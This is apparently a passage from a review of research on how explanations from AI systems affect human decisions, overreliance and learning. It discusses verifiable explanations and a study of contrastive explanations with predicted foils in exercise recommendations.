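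An officer who sees arguments for both sides but not the AI's verdict has to weigh the arguments, whereas a fact-and-foil explanation tells the officer what tipped the AI's recommendation. People unsurprisingly rely less on a verdict they haven't seen, so Si and colleagues' result doesn't show that fact-and-foil explanations reduce overreliance. To find out how much of the effect came from the arguments, they would have needed a group that saw the verdict along with both arguments.

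Newer models can write one-sided explanations that help with some tasks, such as the logic problems in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. But that experiment never showed people the arguments for and against the AI's answer together.

Better models may not make two-sided explanations easier to judge. In the investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-5.4 argued for whichever ranking of three companies the researchers assigned, and still changed many people's minds. Such a model can presumably also argue convincingly for a false claim. If so, readers who choose the more persuasive side will do little better than chance unless they can check the arguments against something else.

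### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI states whether there is a way through a maze and explains a "yes" by drawing the route. Finding a route may take a long time, but anyone can follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. People can then accept the good routes and work on the mazes where the AI has failed.

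Under these conditions, people and AI together can do better than either would alone, which Fok and Weld call complementary performance. Even an inaccurate AI can contribute. Suppose a person classifies images correctly 80% of the time, and an AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always show whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the other images unaided, so their joint accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

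A list of important features doesn't allow this kind of check. It can occasionally reveal an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But an AI can be wrong for reasons that look sensible, or right for reasons that look strange. And a reader who spots a bad reason still has to work out the correct answer.

The argument applies to counterfactuals too, since an altered loan application can expose an absurd rule but can't show whether Jane will repay.

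Several results fit this account. In a meta-analysis, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that adding explanations to the AI's predictions had no effect on performance, as one would expect if most explanations can't be checked. In Cohen and colleagues' logic problems, by contrast, readers could compare each step with the text, and people who saw the explanations did better than the AI.

*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* tested 501 people on whether to pick mushrooms that an AI had identified. Photographs of similar mushrooms improved decisions more than highlighted image areas or named visual concepts. All three types of explanation seemed to work especially well when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong identification or trust a correct one. People can compare a photograph with the mushroom in front of them, although a superficial resemblance could also mislead them.

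Lee and Chew's result is harder to interpret. A therapist can partly check the AI's assessment by watching whether the patient's movement has the fault that the counterfactual describes, and therapists did rely less on wrong assessments than laypeople did. But this was true with both types of explanation, which suggests that their knowledge helped them regardless of which explanation they saw. Fok and Weld allow for the effect of knowledge, since someone who doesn't know what a correct solution looks like can't verify one.

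The fact-checking experiment is a more serious difficulty. Wikipedia passages are about as good a way to check a factual claim as most people will ever have, and these contained all the evidence needed 81.5% of the time. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both its explanation and the passages were right only 43% of the time. That was not significantly better than people who saw only the explanation, and it was lower than the 54% for people who saw only the passages. People who saw both took about 2.7 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for those who saw only the explanation, so most of them probably read the passages. Evidently, people who can check an answer don't always do it well once they have read a confident explanation.

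Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree, and ten paragraphs of text are far more work to check than a line through a maze. None of the groups in the fact-checking experiment outperformed ChatGPT, whose verdicts were right 78% of the time, though people who saw both its explanation and the passages came close, with about 77%. Treating verification as a matter of degree also makes the theory hard to refute, because if an explanation fails, one can always conclude that it was too hard to verify. A proper test would have independent judges rate how easy each explanation was to check before anyone knew whether it had helped.

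The argument also changes what counts as good calibration in tasks such as lending. An AI might recommend loans for two applicants with identical data, one of whom repays while the other defaults. By the usual measure, the loan officer was right to follow the first recommendation and wrong to follow the second, although the officer could not have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following the AI is appropriate whenever it is expected to do better than the person.

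Some of the overreliance in the loan and recidivism experiments may therefore have been unavoidable. If a defendant with every sign of low risk goes on to reoffend, even a contrastive explanation can't help the reader foresee it. This may partly explain Wang and Yin's result for counterfactuals in the recidivism task. But feature contributions did better in the same task, which suggests that there were other reasons too, unless they did better only on understanding and awareness of uncertainty.

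Fok and Weld also suggest a case in which a comparison should help. Someone has to decide which of a maze's three exits is closest to the start. If the AI recommends an exit and draws only the route to it, they can confirm that the route is open but not that the other exits are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation won't help people outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgement, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit will. People could then compare the three routes, though they would still have to trust that each was the shortest to its exit.

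This is a prediction rather than a result, and comparing options isn't always enough. The contrastive explanations in the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues also compared the AI's recommendation with an alternative, yet they left overreliance unchanged. Readers can compare the lengths of two lines at a glance, but they need some knowledge of exercise to check that pilates improves flexibility more than resistance training does.

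## Whether people learn from contrastive explanations

A loan officer who follows the AI only when it is right makes good decisions, but may learn nothing about lending. That becomes a problem if the AI breaks down or someone has to check its work. Buçinca and colleagues mention accountants whose loss of skill became apparent only after a system for managing fixed assets went out of use, years after it was introduced.

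### Doing well with the AI and doing well without it

People can perform much better with an AI's help but no better once the help is gone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a board game with AI help finished with 27.26 of 64 discs on average, compared with 21.52 for people who played alone. In a round without AI, the two groups performed nearly the same, with a difference of 0.25 discs (95% interval −0.58 to 1.09). The people who had received help still rated their success in that round higher than the other group did.

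Comparing people's scores before and after they use an AI isn't enough to measure learning, because people also improve with practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, scores rose by 1.95 points among people without access to AI and by 1.32 among people who could ask an AI cheaply. Looked at alone, the AI group would seem to have learned from the AI, although it gained less than the people who only practised. (The difference between the groups is weak evidence, with a one-sided p-value just under 0.10.)

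*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect" as the quality of people's decisions after the algorithm is removed, minus the quality they would have reached if they had never had it. A negative value means deskilling. Estimating the effect requires a comparison group that does the same tasks without AI.

### When a recommendation gets in the way

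*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn from contrastive explanations while making decisions. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up in three questions, one before the AI helped, one with its help and one afterwards. The simulated AI was always right. Its explanations were contrastive in that they included only what was relevant to choosing between the two meals.

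The table gives gains as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who goes from 50% to 67% correct has gained 17 of a possible 50 percentage points, a gain of 0.34.

| What the AI provided | Gain with the AI | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and an explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Both, after people had given their own answer (268 people) | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
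| Only an explanation (221 people) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The last column covers questions that people answered without AI help, after which they were told only whether they were right. All three designs helped people while the AI was available, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to significantly more learning than this baseline. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with new participants and got the same result.

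The researchers suggest that people who see a recommendation can accept it without thinking about the explanation. Someone who reads only that avocados are a significant source of fat still has to work out which meal to pick. The explanations were good enough to learn from, since the same sentences produced gains of 0.32 to 0.35 when people received them as feedback after answering.

These results suggest that contrastive explanations aren't enough to make people learn. But the contrast here was slight, because the text didn't mention the other meal or address a mistake the reader was likely to make. Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues built a system that does both.

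### How the system finds the difference

The system has four parts:

1. A task model recommends an exercise for a fictional person. This is the fact.
2. A human model predicts which exercise a layperson would choose. This is the foil.
3. A contrast module works out where the two exercises differ in how well they suit the person.
4. A language model (GPT-4 in this study) turns the differences into a readable explanation.

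The task and human models score each exercise with the same formula but different weights. The formula includes the exercise's intensity, how well it serves the person's goals, and whether it fits their preferences for indoor or outdoor and group or individual activities. The task model's weights come from 322 comparisons between exercises by a kinesiologist, who is also one of the paper's authors. The human model's weights come from 100 choices by 20 crowd workers.

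The contrast module uses only the expert weights. For each dimension, it calculates:

difference = expert weight × score of the fact − expert weight × score of the foil

For Natalie, the retired woman who wants more muscle and flexibility, the AI recommends pilates and the foil is resistance training. With invented numbers, the calculation could look like this:

| Dimension | Expert weight | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
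|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity (0 = no penalty) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muscle building | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 |
| Flexibility | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 − 0 = +4 |
| Indoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In a group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The explanation gives flexibility as a reason for pilates because its difference is positive, and muscle building as an advantage of resistance training because its difference is negative. It leaves out the other dimensions. The differences add up to a 2.5-point lead for pilates.

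The language model receives the names of the two exercises and the dimensions on which each is better. It then adds the everyday knowledge a reader needs to understand why those dimensions matter. For example, if running beats pilates on cardio for someone who wants to lose weight, the model has to add that cardio helps with weight loss. Restricting the model to these dimensions leaves it little room to invent reasons. One of the researchers checked all the explanations and found only occasional mix-ups between indoor and outdoor preferences.

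This step omits the size of the differences. A reader learns that pilates is better for flexibility and worse for muscle building, but not how much more flexibility matters than muscle building. That information could help someone choose an exercise for the next person with competing goals.

The predicted foil was the human model's second choice whenever its first choice matched the expert model's. In a check with 50 new characters, the first choices matched for 60% of them, although individual laypeople picked the best exercise only about 30% of the time. This can happen because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a model learns from all of them. If the characters in the experiment were similar, participants often read that "many people" would choose an exercise that was only the human model's second choice.

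### The experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 American adults online and analysed the data of 628. Each participant chose from seven exercises for each of 24 characters. Four groups received AI recommendations for the middle 14 characters, with a different explanation for each group, and a fifth group had no AI at any stage. The AI's recommendations were correct for ten of the 14 characters.

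The learning score is the share of correct answers in the final five questions, adjusted for how well people did in the first five.

| Explanation | Learning score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| Unilateral | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, with a random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Contrastive, with the participant's own choice as the foil | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Contrastive, with a predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |

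People who saw contrastive explanations with a predicted foil learned significantly more than people who saw unilateral ones (p = 0.02 after correction for multiple comparisons). On average, they gave 0.4 more correct answers out of five, a small to medium effect (d = 0.35). They gave 0.75 more correct answers than people who had no AI (d = 0.65).

People shown predicted foils learned more, and while they had the AI they did about as well as people shown unilateral explanations (56% and 58% correct, not a significant difference). Both groups did far better than people without AI (31%), but worse than they would have done by accepting every recommendation (71%).

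Unilateral explanations didn't lead to significantly more learning than no AI. People may still have learned something from them, since the 95% interval for their effect runs from 0.03 to 0.57.

The comparison with the group without AI may make all the explanations look somewhat more effective than they were. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20%, but only in the groups with AI, so more of the weakest or least attentive participants may have stayed in the group without it. Their adjustment for earlier scores should remove some of this bias. The comparison between predicted foils and unilateral explanations doesn't have this problem, because the same rule applied to both groups. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which tested people on fractions, avoided this kind of problem in its second experiment by excluding participants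 based on a pretest.

There is also some doubt about what people learned. Answers to the final questions counted as correct if they matched the expert model's, which were also the source of the AI's correct recommendations. The expert model recommended boxing and aerobics more often than the human model did. A participant who noticed that the AI often suggested boxing could therefore have improved without understanding why it did. This could also have happened with unilateral explanations, so it doesn't readily explain the advantage of predicted foils.

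### Predicted, random and stated foils

Only one of the three contrastive designs clearly beat unilateral explanations. With a random foil, the learning score was just 0.02 higher than with a unilateral explanation. If comparing any two exercises were enough, the random foil should have helped more. The results suggest that people learn more when the comparison addresses a mistake they might make, but the evidence is weak because the advantage of predicted over random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09, d = 0.26).

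Buçinca and colleagues think the difference was small because even a random exercise usually suits the person in some way. A random treatment for a patient, however, might be absurd, and a doctor would gain nothing from reading why it was worse. The random foil would also have matched the predicted one about a sixth of the time by chance.

When the foil was the participant's own choice, it didn't have to be predicted, but the learning score was 0.43, which was not significantly different from the scores with predicted foils or unilateral explanations. These participants did learn over the 14 assisted questions. Their first answers, given before they saw the AI's recommendation, moved closer to the expert's ranking, while the answers of people without AI didn't improve overall. Perhaps these participants didn't learn more because they got a unilateral explanation whenever they had already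 chosen the AI's exercise. People may also pay less attention to an explanation once they have committed to an answer.

The experiment did not test the simplest alternative, which is to use the task model's second-ranked option as the foil. In a simulation, this option matched the predicted foil 63% of the time. Nobody has tested how much more people learn from using the predicted foil in the other 37% of cases. A bank or hospital would want to know this before deciding whether to collect data on human choices.

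A model of what people choose may also miss what they wonder about after seeing the recommendation. In *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) had 200 people read short stories about everyday events. Some of them judged which alternative a person had in mind when asking why the event happened. Their answers correlated most strongly with what other participants who knew the outcome thought could have happened instead (r = 0.82), and less strongly with what people expected beforehand (r = 0.58).

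Seeing what someone chose can change which alternatives come to mind. A person may not think of opening a window to cool a room, for example, until they see someone do it. The human model in the exercise system learned from people who hadn't seen any recommendation, so it predicts what people would choose before seeing one. That choice may still be the right foil for correcting a mistake, even if the reader would ask about a different one.

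Language models could infer the foil from the situation, but the ones Besch and Gerstenberg tested were unreliable. GPT-5.2 picked the most common human answer in 10 of 15 stories, and Llama 3.1 did so in 12. Guessing among the three options would match it in five on average. Newer models may do better.

### Why people still followed bad advice

Contrastive explanations didn't make people better at rejecting the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI on the same kind of question.

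Buçinca and colleagues thought contrast might reduce overreliance, because earlier studies found that a second suggestion can make people consider alternatives. They think it did not do so here because of how they created the AI's mistakes. To make a mistake believable, they had the AI recommend the human model's most likely wrong answer, and the foil was then the next most likely wrong answer. A participant who carefully compared the two and chose the better one would still be wrong.

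Another of their findings supports this account. When people rejected the AI's recommendation, they were more likely to choose the foil if the explanation had mentioned it. This happened about equally with random and predicted foils, so merely displaying an option seems to have drawn people towards it. Everyone who switched to a predicted foil got the answer wrong.

The overreliance figures also include wrong answers that people would have given without the AI. The AI's wrong recommendations were common human mistakes, so some of the 58% probably reflects what participants already believed. The lower accuracy with AI shows that its mistakes misled some participants, but not how many.

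People who chose first must have failed to improve for a different reason. In earlier research, deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance. Here it didn't, perhaps because participants were told why their own choice was worse. That may be more persuasive than being told why another choice is good, and it can be just as persuasive when the AI is wrong.

The account could be tested by showing the correct exercise as the foil whenever the AI is wrong. If the account is right, overreliance should fall. A real system can't do this deliberately because it can't detect its own errors, but a good human model would sometimes do it by accident.

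### Feeling competent

People who saw a contrastive explanation before deciding, with either a random or a predicted foil, felt more competent at the task than those who had to choose first. They also felt freer to make their own choices than people who chose first or saw unilateral explanations, and about as free as people who had no AI.

People who chose first reported feeling less connected to the AI than any other group with AI help. The questions covered trust and whether they would like to use the AI again. Their response is understandable, because the AI kept explaining why their choice was inferior. A company might reasonably prefer predicted foils for this reason, even without a clear difference in learning.

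Across the groups with AI, learning did not correlate with feeling competent or free to choose, and had a very weak negative correlation with enjoying the task (r = −0.09). People who saw unilateral explanations felt more competent than people without AI, although they hadn't learned significantly more. Feeling connected to the AI correlated with higher accuracy (r = 0.26) but also with more overreliance (r = 0.22), as one would expect if these people followed the AI more often.

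The explanations also made no significant difference to how mentally demanding people found the task, which was measured with a single rating question. If people learned more from predicted foils because these explanations were easier to process, their ratings didn't show it.

### Who learned most

Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to look for other views and weigh new evidence against one's own beliefs. Participants filled in a seven-item questionnaire about it before the task, and the researchers compared high and low scorers within each group.

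| Explanation | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Unilateral | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Contrastive, own choice as foil | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.52 | 0.42 |

With predicted foils, open-minded thinkers had significantly higher learning scores than the others (p = 0.01). Their score was also 0.12 higher than that of open-minded thinkers with unilateral explanations. Among low scorers, the equivalent difference was only 0.04. Most of the average benefit may therefore have gone to one half of the participants, although the paper reports no direct test of whether the benefit differed between the halves. (For low scorers with random foils, its text gives 0.42 instead of the 0.38 in its table.)

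This pattern may arise partly because people who dislike reconsidering skip over contrastive explanations, in which the AI tells them that a choice they may have made is not the best one. That account is incomplete, because the pattern didn't appear among people who chose first, whose own choice the AI criticised most directly.

Need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking hard, made no significant difference to learning in this experiment. With predicted foils, people high in this trait had a learning score of 0.49, and the rest scored 0.47. But in the nutrition study, people high in the trait learned more from explanations without a recommendation (0.39 against 0.26). People had to work out the answer themselves in that design, which may be why the trait mattered there.

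### Later studies

The exercise experiment covered only one task, and its participants were online non-experts who were tested right after the assisted questions. Nobody knows whether they would have kept the advantage for a week. The task also involved many facts that people could learn and reuse. Buçinca and colleagues expect less learning in tasks such as hiring, which have fewer such facts. They also made sure that the explanations contained true facts even when the recommendation was wrong, but an explanation that teaches well could teach false facts just as effectively.

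Professionals might need a different foil. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which clinicians wanted an AI to explain why its suggestion differed from established guidelines. A hospital could use the guideline's treatment as the foil, without having to model what doctors get wrong. No one has tested whether doctors would learn from these explanations.

Later related studies give little direct evidence either way. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people learning how a robot behaves saw examples of common misconceptions. The examples didn't significantly raise their rated understanding (p = 0.25), and the researchers suspect that examples contradicting people's beliefs confused them. But these ratings may be a poor measure of learning, since feeling competent was unrelated to learning in the exercise experiment.

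*Beyond Scores* (2026) found a more encouraging result for trainee teachers learning to assess students. Their errors fell most when they had the full set of explanations, including contrastive ones. The trainees described the contrastive explanations as a way to explore how a diagnosis changes, which makes these explanations closer to counterfactuals than to comparisons with a likely mistake. Because the trainees got several kinds of explanation together, the study can't show how much the contrastive ones contributed.

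Other ways of making people think harder have not reliably raised their scores above those of people who never had AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback encouraging people to reflect on how they used a language model led them to hand over less of the work to it, but on a later test without AI, they did about as well as people who had never had it. The higher scores with predicted foils would therefore be notable if other researchers could reproduce them.

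*Publications*, the list of papers from the Harvard research group CHARM, includes the original study but shows no replication among the 2026 papers. It also includes a paper on adaptive support by several of the same researchers. In an earlier version, which appeared in 2024 as *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers treated accuracy and learning as separate goals and trained a program to choose the type of help that served one or the other. The program could improve accuracy compared with always giving the same help, but the researchers still saw a critical need for explanations that reliably help people learn.
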